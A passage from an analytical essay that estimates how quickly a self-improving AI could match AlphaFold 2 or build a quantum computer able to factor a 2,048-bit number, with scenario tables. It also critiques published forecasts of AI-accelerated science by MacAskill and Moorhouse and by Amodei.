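| Wait for enough sequences (assumed) | 5 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| **Total** (the longer wait) | **5 years** | **13 years** | **20 years** |

Even a brilliant algorithm would not have been enough in 1994 unless it could work with far fewer related sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that AlphaFold 2 mainly learns how alignments of related sequences correspond to structures, and that nobody has shown its design works without them. A method that predicted a protein's shape from one sequence and basic physics would remove the longest wait in the table. Researchers have since built networks that do not take an alignment as input, but trained them on databases that did not exist in 1994.

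### Starting today with no structures

Now suppose the AI has today's chips and sequence databases, but nobody has ever determined a protein's structure. The final training takes days, so *D* makes up nearly all of the total.

The smallest archive with good evidence behind it has 10,000 chains. OpenFold reached an early score of 0.81 with that many, compared with 0.83 with the full archive. A finished network scores about 0.90, and nobody has shown that 10,000 chains are enough to reach that. The low case assumes that 10,000 are enough, the middle case assumes 30,000, and the high case assumes 140,000, about the number available to DeepMind.

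At $100,000 per structure, the average that RCSB PDB's *Impact* uses, the middle case costs $3 billion. That is a lot for a biology project but far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest technology companies spend on data centres each year.

Even with funding, determining a structure typically takes about a year, according to Jumper. In 2024 the PDB released about 15,300 structures, of which 9,241 came from X-ray crystallography, 5,793 from electron microscopes and 311 from nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. Releases of X-ray structures have averaged about 10,000 a year since 2019. The recent growth has come from electron microscopes, which don't need crystals but work best on large proteins and complexes.

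The instruments could probably handle far more. Most X-ray work uses synchrotrons, large ring-shaped machines that produce very bright X-rays. If 100 experimental stations each measured 100 crystals a day for 200 days a year, they would produce two million sets of measurements, about 200 times the number of X-ray structures released. If 300 leading electron microscopes each took two days per set and ran for 300 days a year, they would produce 45,000 sets, almost eight times the number of electron-microscope structures released. The station and microscope counts are assumptions, and many measurements are repeats or too poor to use. Even so, X-ray beam time does not seem to be the main limit.

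Obtaining a sample worth measuring is harder. Many proteins clump together, fall apart or don't crystallise. In large projects, researchers determined structures for roughly one in 20 of the proteins they started on. At that rate, 10,000 structures require 200,000 attempts. The attempts are independent, so more robots and technicians could run them at the same time. In principle, *D* could shrink to little more than the time a single protein takes, which is weeks to months when all goes well.

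The first structures would take longer. Calculating a structure requires both the brightness and the phase (the wave's position in its cycle) of each scattered X-ray, but a detector records only the brightness. Crystallographers today usually estimate the phases by starting from a similar protein of known shape. Without an archive, they would have to put heavier atoms such as selenium into each protein and work out the phases from their effect, which requires extra preparation and better crystals. The cases allow three months to a year for getting started.

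| Starting today with no structures | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures needed (assumed) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| Cost at $100,000 each | $1 billion | $3 billion | $14 billion |
| Structures per year (assumed) | 45,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Getting started (assumed) | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| **Total** | **6 months** | **2.5 years** | **10 years** |

The table omits research on the network because most of it could be done while the archive grew. A thousand structures, enough to begin comparing designs, would arrive within a month at today's rate.

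A clever AI could also get by with fewer structures. Early methods used related sequences, without any known structures, to work out which parts of a protein touch. The AI could use these methods to sketch rough shapes for thousands of families, then send the laboratories only the proteins it was least sure of. Training on more varied structures helps. In Ahdritz and colleagues' tests, networks trained on 5%, 10% and 50% of the known fold types scored 0.57, 0.68 and 0.79. But the AI could only choose which proteins the laboratories attempted, and those that crystallised would still tend to be the easy ones.

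### Changing one assumption tenfold

The table starts from the middle case each time and changes a single assumption.

| Start | Middle case | Assumption changed | Ten times larger | Ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 months | Rounds of research | 2.8 years | 5 weeks |
| 2018 | 4 months | Speed of the AI's thinking | 12 weeks | 18 months |
| 1994 | 13 years | Computation needed | 13 years | 13 years |
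| 1994 | 13 years | Sequences needed | 17 years | 10 years |
| Today, no structures | 2.5 years | Structures needed | 20 years | 8 months |
| Today, no structures | 2.5 years | Computation for final training | About 2.5 years | About 2.5 years |

For the AI of 2018, thinking ten times faster saves only about six weeks, because each round still includes 13 hours of training. More chips would shorten the training somewhat. In Zhu and colleagues' improved version, eight times as many chips made each step 2.8 times faster. With the same speedup, the middle case for 2018 would fall from 124 days to about 74. Reducing the number of rounds would help much more, so the AI's research judgement matters more than its speed.

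The 1994 estimate is the least sensitive to changes in its inputs, even though those inputs are the most uncertain. Computing power and sequence databases were both growing exponentially, so needing ten times as much of either meant waiting about four more years. In the middle case, the computing would also be finished by the time enough sequences were available, so a tenfold error in the amount of computation doesn't change the estimate. This stability depends on chipmakers and sequencing laboratories continuing to progress as they did. If their progress had stopped in 1994, the computing alone would have taken 390 years in the middle case.

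If the AI starts with no structures, the time it takes is roughly proportional to the number it needs, and existing experiments leave that number uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Fully training networks on archives of 10,000 and 30,000 chains would narrow the range considerably. An AlphaFold 2 run costs about $34,000, which is very little compared with the $13 billion difference between the forecast's cases.

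### Adding proteins with more than one shape

Suppose the AI of 2018 also had to predict every main shape of proteins that change shape. Designing the network might again take about four months, but there is much less data. Bryant and Noé could hold back only 244 alternative shapes for testing, and Chakravarty and colleagues had only 92 fold-switching proteins.

If related sequences contain enough evidence to find the other shapes, as Wayment-Steele's group argues, the AI needs only a better method and the total stays at a few months. If the network has to see many examples, laboratories must measure more of them. Laboratories released about 11,000 structures in 2018. At that rate, if they could devote one in 20 structures to new alternative shapes, they would add about 500 a year. A thousand more examples would take two years, and 10,000 would take 20.

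| Starting in 2018, with alternative shapes | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples needed (assumed) | None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to measure them at 500 a year (assumed) | None | 2 years | 20 years |
| Research and final training | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| **Total** | **4 months** | **2.3 years** | **20 years** |

With the same AI and chips, this harder target makes the high case 60 times as long as the low one. A larger network might make better use of few examples. *SeedFold* (2025) suggests that current networks may be too narrow, meaning they store too few numbers about each amino acid or pair of amino acids, and that widening them may work better than adding layers. But it also notes that experimental structures remain limited, and a wider network would not add more.

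The leaderboard would need changing too. Lee and Porter point out that the tests of SimpleFold, a recent network from Apple, scored the whole protein rather than the region that switches. If 30 of a protein's 200 amino acids switch, a prediction that got only those 30 wrong would still look 85% correct. An AI could keep raising such a score over a hundred rounds without learning to predict the switch.

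The AI could check early whether it needed new measurements by using Ahdritz and colleagues' method of training on ever smaller samples. It could train networks on 50, 100 and 200 of the known pairs of shapes and test them all on the same unseen pairs. If the success rate rose steadily with the number of examples, the AI should order experiments at once, because the measurements would take years. If the rate stayed flat, a thousand more examples of the same kind would probably not help, and the AI should look for a different method first.

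## Worked estimate for a useful quantum computer

Suppose a self-improving AI starts building a quantum computer today that can factor a 2,048-bit number. The work divides into theory, error correction and hardware, and hardware takes most of the time in the estimate below.

A smaller machine would come sooner. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* considers one with 100 good logical qubits that can run about 100,000 operations. Such a machine would need thousands of physical qubits. The paper adds that existing devices are nowhere near useful for chemistry or the physics of materials.

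### Theory: a proof in three days

On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing, in 2008.

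The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of bits. Theorists count how many times an algorithm looks up a bit, and call each lookup a query, though a quantum algorithm can look up a combination of many bits in one query. The core of Shor's factoring algorithm needs far fewer queries than any ordinary method because its input repeats at regular intervals, which almost no random string does. The conjecture implies that an advantage this large requires structure of some kind, because on most strings an ordinary algorithm could come close to the quantum result with a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of the number the quantum algorithm uses.

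If a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in that probability when the bit flips. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and variance at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/*d*)⁷. An ordinary algorithm can therefore look up the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly affect the probability.

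The guarantee is very loose. Under the proof's bound, an ordinary algorithm could need up to 7 × 10³⁴ queries to match a ten-query quantum algorithm to within 0.1 on 90% of inputs. Reading the whole string would take fewer queries for any string that fits in a computer. But unlike the best earlier bounds for general polynomials, this one does not grow exponentially.

Turturean chose the problem and built the software, in which copies of an Anthropic model searched earlier papers, proposed and combined ideas, and supervised one another. He describes the model only as non-public, but 72news.ru (2026), citing *New Scientist*, identifies it as Fable 5.2. On the third day, the copies wrote a complete proof with an exponent of 22. They later lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7 in the final version, and Lean checked all three versions. The three days don't include the time Turturean spent building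 the software, or the time it spent on any problems it failed to solve.

Making the proof understandable took further work. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains a simplified version with weaker exponents. The four theorists, three at Stanford and one at MIT, used Anthropic's public models to prepare it. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson says he doesn't fully understand the proof but believes it is correct. A second proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), appeared the same month.

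None of this brings a quantum computer closer. The theorem rules out one kind of speed-up, which Aaronson already considered unlikely. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input has the structure needed for a speed-up. Blanc and colleagues also point out that the corresponding claim is false for search problems, where the task is to find something, not to answer yes or no.

In quantum computing, theory is far ahead of engineering. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), theorists had established by late 1996 that a noisy quantum computer could efficiently imitate a perfect one if the noise was low enough. Thirty years later, nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to be useful. Whether an estimate allows days or months for theory therefore has little effect on the total, unless the theory reduces the size of the machine.

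### Codes, distance and decoders

Some of the physical qubits in a logical qubit, called data qubits, store the information. The others check whether groups of data qubits still agree in the right way, without revealing the stored information. The distance *d* of an error-correcting code is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information without changing the result of any check. Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct any one, two and three errors, respectively.

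In the surface code, the best-known design, the data qubits form a *d* × *d* grid with *d*² − 1 check qubits among them. A larger grid can correct more errors but also has more parts that can fail. It helps only if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold, *p*ₜₕ. Below that, the logical error rate falls roughly as

(*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2)

so raising the distance by two divides the error rate by Λ = *p*ₜₕ/*p*. If physical errors are at half the threshold, each such step halves the logical errors, and a thousandfold improvement takes ten steps. If they are at a tenth of the threshold, it takes three.

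Many combinations of errors produce the same check results, so a program called the decoder has to estimate which combination most likely occurred. A better decoder lowers the logical error rate on the same hardware.

Google's AlphaQubit was an early sign that neural networks could decode the surface code well. *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that *Nature* published in 2024. On data from Google's Sycamore chip at distance 5, AlphaQubit made errors in 2.75% of rounds, compared with 2.92% for the best previous decoder, a reduction of only about 6%. It also scaled badly. According to *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), its computation per round grows with the fourth power of the distance, so going from distance 5 to 25 would take 625 times as much.

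Harvard's decoder, Cascade, made larger gains. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*. A code looks much the same at every position, so Cascade's neural network applies the same learned rules everywhere. They tested it on the Gross code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. A surface code of the same distance needs 144 data qubits for each logical qubit. With physical errors at 0.1%, Cascade reached a logical error rate of about one in ten billion per round, about 17 times lower than Relay's, a fast conventional decoder.

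Cascade also showed that these codes work better than their distance suggests. The smallest harmful combinations of errors are very rare, so at moderate noise most failures come from larger combinations, which drop off much faster as the hardware improves. At that noise level, halving the physical error rate cuts logical errors by a factor of about 2,000, compared with about 84 at very low noise.

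For the surface code, Gu and colleagues' neural network decoder reaches one error in a billion at distance 15, while a standard decoder needs distance 19. This reduces the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 721 to 449, or almost 40%. The results come from simulated noise, though, and a neural network is not guaranteed to correct every small set of errors. *CoDecoder* (2026) reports another group's reconstruction, which came within about 5% of the published error rates at three of four noise levels and differed by 19% at the fourth.

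Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for trapped ions or neutral atoms, where a round takes about a millisecond, but too slow for the microsecond rounds of superconducting chips. *CoDecoder* reduced the decoding time tenfold by passing only 5% of cases to Cascade, but this increased failures by 2%. Newer codes can hold hundreds of logical qubits in about a thousand data qubits, but Cascade's performance on them is unclear, according to *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (2026).

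Because researchers can test decoders on ordinary computers, an AI could improve them much as it would have improved a protein network. If the work needed 100 rounds of one day each, as in the middle case of the AlphaFold estimate, it would take a little over three months.

### Why the training data is cheap

A full description of 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, that is about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes), and every additional qubit doubles it. Describing 98 qubits, the number in Quantinuum's Helios computer, would take about 5 × 10³⁰ bytes.

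Generating a decoder's training data takes far less memory, because a program can track how errors move through the restricted set of operations in the checking circuits without storing the amplitudes. Each example records only which checks changed and whether the logical qubit flipped. AlphaQubit trained on two billion simulated examples. At distance 5, a run of 25 rounds produces 600 check results, or 75 bytes, so two billion examples of that size would fit in about 150 gigabytes.

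Researchers then tune the network on data from the actual chip. Bausch and colleagues used 19,880 runs from Sycamore for this. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) generated between 100,000 and 25 million examples with the free simulator Stim, then tuned its networks on 45,000 runs from the same chip.

Low error rates also make training difficult, because a decoder that fails once in ten billion rounds gives a network almost no failures to learn from. Gu and colleagues avoided this by training at one high noise level, where failures are common. The network still worked well when the logical error rate was ten million times lower.

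Useful calculations also need operations outside the restricted set, and these make quantum computers hard to simulate. Simulated noise can also differ from the noise in a real machine. Quantinuum trained two decoder networks entirely on an emulator of Helios. On the real machine at distance 5, the networks failed in 37 and 29 of 21,600 runs, while a conventional decoder failed in 17. The emulator may have missed something about the hardware, or the networks may have needed more training.

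### The hardware record

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from Helios, which stored one logical qubit in charged barium atoms. The machine can move the atoms around so that any two can interact. The experiment used a colour code, an alternative to the surface code that needs fewer physical qubits at the same distance. At distance 7, the logical qubit failed about five times per million rounds, or 0.0005%. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives a rate about 150 times higher, 0.0772%, for Google's Willow, a superconducting chip. Google's 2024 paper on Willow reported 0.143%, so the 0.0772% figure presumably comes from a later test.

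The record is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Lavasani and colleagues give a range of three to nine failures per million rounds, with 68% confidence. They estimate that each step in distance divides the error rate by 12. The error rate fell by a factor of about 14 from distance 3 to 5 but only about 8 from 5 to 7, although three failures are too few to tell whether the improvement is really shrinking.

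The table extends the measurements to larger codes on the assumption that the gain stays at 12.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Failures per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 in 1,800 (measured) |
| 5 | 37 | 1 in 26,000 (measured) |
| 7 | 73 | 1 in 200,000 (measured) |
| 11 | 181 | 1 in 29 million |
| 15 | 337 | 1 in 4 billion |
| 17 | 433 | 1 in 50 billion |

Bausch and colleagues estimate that factoring a 2,000-bit number requires less than one error in ten billion logical operations. Distance 17 would meet this requirement. If the gain per step were only 8, the machine would need distance 19 and 541 physical qubits per logical qubit, so uncertainty about the gain has only a modest effect on the estimate.

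Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits with its technology and 900,000 with a competing superconducting system. The second figure may be too high. If each step in code distance roughly halves the error rate of Willow, Google's superconducting chip, reaching an error rate of one in ten billion would take about 5,600 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 560,000 for 100 logical qubits.

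Other tests on Helios show how much work remains. Lavasani and colleagues also found about 70 errors per million operations between two logical qubits at distance 5, but they couldn't test distance 7 because the machine has too few qubits. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports a compact code that stored two logical qubits in 20 data qubits, with about 46 errors per million rounds.

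Some improvements did not require a new machine. Early in the Helios experiment, certain checks changed more often than expected. The researchers traced this to inaccurate tracking of the qubits' phases and fixed it in software. An AI could probably have found the fault faster, but only after someone had built the machine and collected the data.

### Errors that correction may not remove

At the end of a November 2026 article, 72news.ru reported that physicists had found errors that quantum error correction could not eliminate, casting doubt on whether quantum computers would ever be practical. The article credits the newspaper *Vzglyad* but doesn't name the physicists, the machine or the type of error, so it gives too little detail to change an estimate.

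The formula for logical errors assumes that errors are mostly independent, but a single event that disturbs many qubits at once can defeat a code of any practical distance. Google's researchers found such bursts about once an hour in their 2024 work on Willow. At that rate, a five-day factoring run would suffer about 120 of them and would almost certainly fail. Engineers would have to make such bursts at least a hundred times rarer or find a way to recover from them.

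On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations between errors more than one round apart. But their distance-7 test covered only 580,000 rounds, so an event that occurs once in a billion rounds would almost certainly not have shown up. If a longer test did find such an event, the AI would have to identify its physical cause, which could add several hardware iterations.

### How many qubits factoring needs

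Better theory has already greatly reduced the estimated size of the machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week and the same assumed error rate.

A later design needs only about 100,000 physical qubits, as Aaronson discusses in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. It uses LDPC codes, the family that includes the Gross code. These codes store more logical qubits in the same hardware but need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to make on a superconducting chip. Aaronson also expects quantum computers to break elliptic-curve encryption slightly sooner than RSA-2048, because it uses shorter, 256-bit keys.

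The estimated number of qubits needed fell 200-fold in about seven years, with no change in the assumed hardware quality. An AI that can prove an 18-year-old conjecture in days might well reduce it further. There must be a minimum, but nobody knows what it is.

A useful quantum computer must be fast as well as large. Gidney's estimate assumes that each round of checks takes a microsecond, as on a superconducting chip. A calculation that takes five days at that speed would take almost 14 years if each round took a millisecond. Trapped-ion machines can save some rounds because any two qubits can interact directly, but they would still need to be much faster. The technology with the lowest error rate may therefore not be the first to factor a large number.

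Several developers are aiming for 2029. IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations, and Quantinuum plans a fully error-corrected system. IBM's machine would be much more useful than anything available today, but it couldn't factor a 2,048-bit number, which takes billions of operations.

Aaronson (2025) wrote that an error-corrected quantum computer might run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. He later clarified that factoring 15 would count.

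### Microsoft's halved timeline

Microsoft also expects a commercially valuable machine by 2029. Its *Introducing Majorana 2* attributes part of the progress to AI agents and claims that the company has halved its original timeline. Blockport's *Microsoft’s Majorana 2* gives the original target as 2033. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI helps Microsoft speed-up viable quantum computer* (2026) places the announcement at a 2026 conference, so the remaining time fell from about seven years to three.

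Before each device can work, engineers have to set hundreds of parameters and then measure the qubits. Microsoft says each job took a person weeks, and that an agent cut the time "by orders of magnitude". Agents also traced strange fabrication data to an uncalibrated temperature sensor. Zulfi Alam, a Microsoft vice-president, hopes simulation will let his team find the right recipe for a material with a single experiment.

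But Microsoft credits the chip's large improvements in quality largely to switching its material from aluminium to lead. It acknowledges that this research took years and began long before the company had such agents. It doesn't separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by the new material, and both dates are its own forecasts. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how much AI speeds up quantum hardware.

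Physicists also dispute whether the qubits are what Microsoft says they are. Its design relies on Majorana zero modes, states at the ends of a tiny wire that should protect information from local disturbances. A Microsoft-backed group retracted a 2018 paper on these states in 2021. When *Nature* published Microsoft's next major result in February 2025, its editors noted that the measurements were not evidence of these states. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, has argued that Microsoft's test for the states is unreliable, which the company denies.

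Microsoft reports that the new qubits last 20 seconds on average, a thousand times longer than before. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows that the number of electrons on the wire rarely switches between odd and even, but not why. In 2025 the company's researchers measured lifetimes of 12.4 milliseconds and 14.5 microseconds on an earlier device, one for each of the two kinds of measurement a qubit needs. Twenty seconds is about 1,600 times the longer lifetime, so the new figure probably refers to the same kind of measurement. The announcement doesn't give a second lifetime or describe a logical qubit or calculation.

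### Counting the hardware cycles

Each version of the hardware has to go through design, fabrication, cooling and measurement before engineers know what to change. The total time is therefore roughly

number of cycles × length of a cycle + final construction

The table below uses two published durations, Microsoft's "weeks" for tuning and "weeks" for measuring. The other durations are assumptions for a superconducting or similar chip.

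| Step | Without AI agents | With a very fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Fabrication and packaging | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Installation and cooling | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Tuning | 4 weeks | 3–4 days |
| Measurement | 4 weeks | 3–4 days |
| **Total** | **34 weeks** | **20 weeks** |

Even with almost instant thinking, the cycle becomes only 1.7 times faster. If agents shortened only tuning and measurement, each cycle would still take about 27 weeks. Shortening those two steps could cut seven years to three only if they took up more than half of every cycle.

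Measurement may also take longer than the table allows. To observe ten failures at a rate of one in ten billion, engineers need 100 billion rounds. That takes 28 hours at a microsecond per round but more than three years at a millisecond. Testing 100 logical qubits at once would cut the three years to about 12 days.

The number of cycles is harder to estimate. Quantinuum and its predecessor at Honeywell released machines with 10 qubits in 2020, 32 in 2023 and 98 in 2025, so each generation had about three times as many qubits as the last and took about 30 months. At that rate, going from 98 qubits to 100,000 would take seven generations. IBM also roughly tripled the number of qubits on its chips each year, from 127 in 2021 to 1,121 in 2023, but then returned to smaller chips with fewer errors. Both companies did this work without much help from AI.

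The middle case below assumes that each generation is three times as large as the last and takes one year, which is enough time for two or three 20-week cycles. The low case assumes that each generation is ten times as large as the last and works after a single cycle. The high case assumes that Quantinuum's past pace continues and uses Gidney's figure of a million qubits.

| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | Low | Middle | High |
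|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits needed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Growth per generation (assumed) | 10-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Generations | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Length of a generation (assumed) | 20 weeks | 1 year | 30 months |
| Final construction (assumed) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| **Total** | **about 2 years** | **9 years** | **about 25 years** |

The low case would finish around the start of 2029, the year the developers are targeting for smaller machines. It requires three tenfold increases in a row without a failed design, which no company has achieved while also reducing errors.

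The next table varies the number and length of the generations together and keeps construction at two years.

| Generations | 20 weeks each | 1 year each | 30 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 years | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| 7 | 4.7 years | 9 years | 19.5 years |
| 14 | 7.4 years | 16 years | 37 years |

In the middle case, an AI that designed, tuned and measured another ten times faster would save only about seven months. A tenfold reduction in the number of qubits, like the one from Gidney's 2025 estimate to the later design, would remove two generations and save two years. Cascade's saving of almost 40% is equivalent to less than half a generation. Theory and error correction therefore affect the estimate mainly by changing what the engineers have to build.

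The starting point of 98 qubits could be too pessimistic. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in a single array, although they did not run error-corrected calculations on them. If an AI could bring such an array up to Helios's quality without shrinking it, three more generations, each three times larger than the last, would be enough. The middle case would then fall to five years plus the time that improvement took.

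A more radical shortcut would be to link many small machines. About 1,000 copies of Helios would have 100,000 qubits in total, and factories could build the copies at the same time. Engineers would need to develop connections good enough to carry quantum information between the machines. That would also take hardware cycles, but they could be much shorter than the cycles for ever larger processors, so an AI might do better to work on the connections first.

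### Why AlphaFold's speed does not carry over

In the middle case for 2018, an AI would have matched AlphaFold 2 in about four months, mostly spent testing 100 successive designs at a day each. If quantum hardware also needed 100 successive cycles, at 20 weeks each, the work would take 38 years. The middle case for a quantum computer includes only about 18 cycles, so it already assumes the AI learns a great deal from each one.

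Quantum engineers also have nothing like the Protein Data Bank to learn from. The closest equivalent is each company's records, such as the nearly two decades of data that Microsoft's agents now search. These records can help an AI avoid old mistakes, but because they describe small devices, they don't include the types of error that appear only when thousands of qubits run together.

For some problems, a quantum computer may have to be built before an AI can be trained to solve them. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* identifies no fundamental barrier to AI predicting the behaviour of electrons in complex molecules, as it has predicted the shapes of proteins. It suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of accurate training data. A quantum computer may be the only feasible way to produce enough of this data.

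Useful quantum computers would also spread more slowly than AlphaFold 2 did. Once DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, any laboratory could copy the program and predict a protein structure within minutes. A company that built the first machine able to factor a 2,048-bit number would have a proven design, but each additional machine would take months or years to build.

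## Judging published forecasts of faster science

The best-known forecasts of AI-driven science cover a whole field or the whole economy, and they differ widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by about half a percent over a decade. Much of this gap arises because the forecasts predict different things and assume different kinds of AI.

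### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse time their forecast from the point when AI systems can together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, possibly within one. The fast decade would begin soon afterwards, perhaps a few years later.

Their century of progress is an average across all technology, measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP grows about 1.25% a year in their model, so it multiplies by about 3.5 over a century. They point out that the average could rise this much with no progress in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. The forecast could therefore come true without any new drugs or a useful quantum computer.

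Their model is

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. They set β at 2.4, which makes new ideas harder to find as technology improves.

Making progress ten times faster at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort. Effort then has to keep growing ten times as fast as usual, because ideas are also getting harder to find ten times as fast. The number of researchers normally grows about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use 40% a year for ten years:

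21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse's requirement is somewhat too low. A century of 4% growth multiplies the number of researchers by about 50, but ten years of 40% growth multiplies it by only 29. Using 50 instead of 29 raises the requirement to about 1,100. If effort instead starts at its normal level and grows at a steady rate, it has to rise about 2,600-fold, because the early years contribute little. MacAskill and Moorhouse round their requirement to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which gives 10,000. Applying the same allowance to 2,600 gives 26,000.

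They compare this with the growth of AI research effort. They estimate that the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the work done per unit of computing power grows tenfold a year, so effort grows 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop, and effort grows fivefold a year. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

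| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |
| How many times the 10,000-fold requirement | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| How many times the 26,000-fold requirement | 380 | 4 billion |

The paper's closing argument uses a ten-billion-fold rise as the conservative case, but the figure in its table is ten-million-fold, which matches fivefold annual growth for ten years. Correcting this reduces the conservative margin from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. That would cover a modest error in the allowance for experiments, but perhaps not a large one.

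### How much depends on the allowance for experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that experiments would delay progress only moderately. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the rest. Companies would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories and automate them. These are good reasons to expect some gain, but they don't show that a factor of ten is enough.

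In a footnote, the researchers divide research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical work and equipment, *P*:

*S* = *C*^γ × *P*^(1−γ)

They set γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the United States. If *P* doesn't grow, *C* has to grow by the factor required for *S*, raised to the power 1/γ. The table applies this formula to the 2,600-fold requirement.

| γ, the weight on thinking | Rise in thinking needed for a century in a decade |
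|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600-fold |
| 0.7 | 76,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 7 million-fold |
| 0.4 | 340 million-fold |
| 0.3 | 240 billion-fold |

If γ is 0.7, the allowance should be about 29 instead of 10, which changes little. But the conservative scenario fails once γ falls slightly below 0.5, while the aggressive one still succeeds down to about 0.25.

This formula also assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. The CES formula allows for a ceiling on what thinking alone can achieve. With a weight of 0.3 on equipment and the manufacturing value of −0.4 for ρ, unlimited thinking could raise *S* only about 20-fold. Even if AI reached that ceiling on the first day, the decade would yield about 45 years of progress. If laboratories and equipment also grew tenfold on the first day, it would yield about 96 years. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI could expand the physical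 side of research.

Another footnote tests a version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster than today, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that "the case no longer seems clear". But progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. With steady growth, the average would be about seven times today's speed, or 70 years of progress in ten, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

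Their conclusion is plausible for fields where computers do most of the testing. It is much less certain for the average of all technology, and it is little help with a single hardware problem. The model does not include the roughly 18 successive hardware cycles in the middle estimate for a quantum computer.

### Why Amodei stops at tenfold

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a narrower forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that AI will bring 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5–10 years. He counts the 5–10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can direct laboratory robots and human staff. He repeats this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

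Dario Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic classed none of its own AI research as fully autonomous, so the period his forecast covers, which begins when powerful AI arrives, had probably not started by then.

To estimate the speed-up, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks intelligence has limited returns in the same way, and lists five things that could hold it back:

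- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Some of these limits could loosen over time. For example, an AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slower animal test.

His tenfold figure comes from the history of biology. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools such as CRISPR gene editing, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make at least ten a year. Over 5–10 years, that would give 50–100 discoveries, which would take 50–100 years at the old rate.

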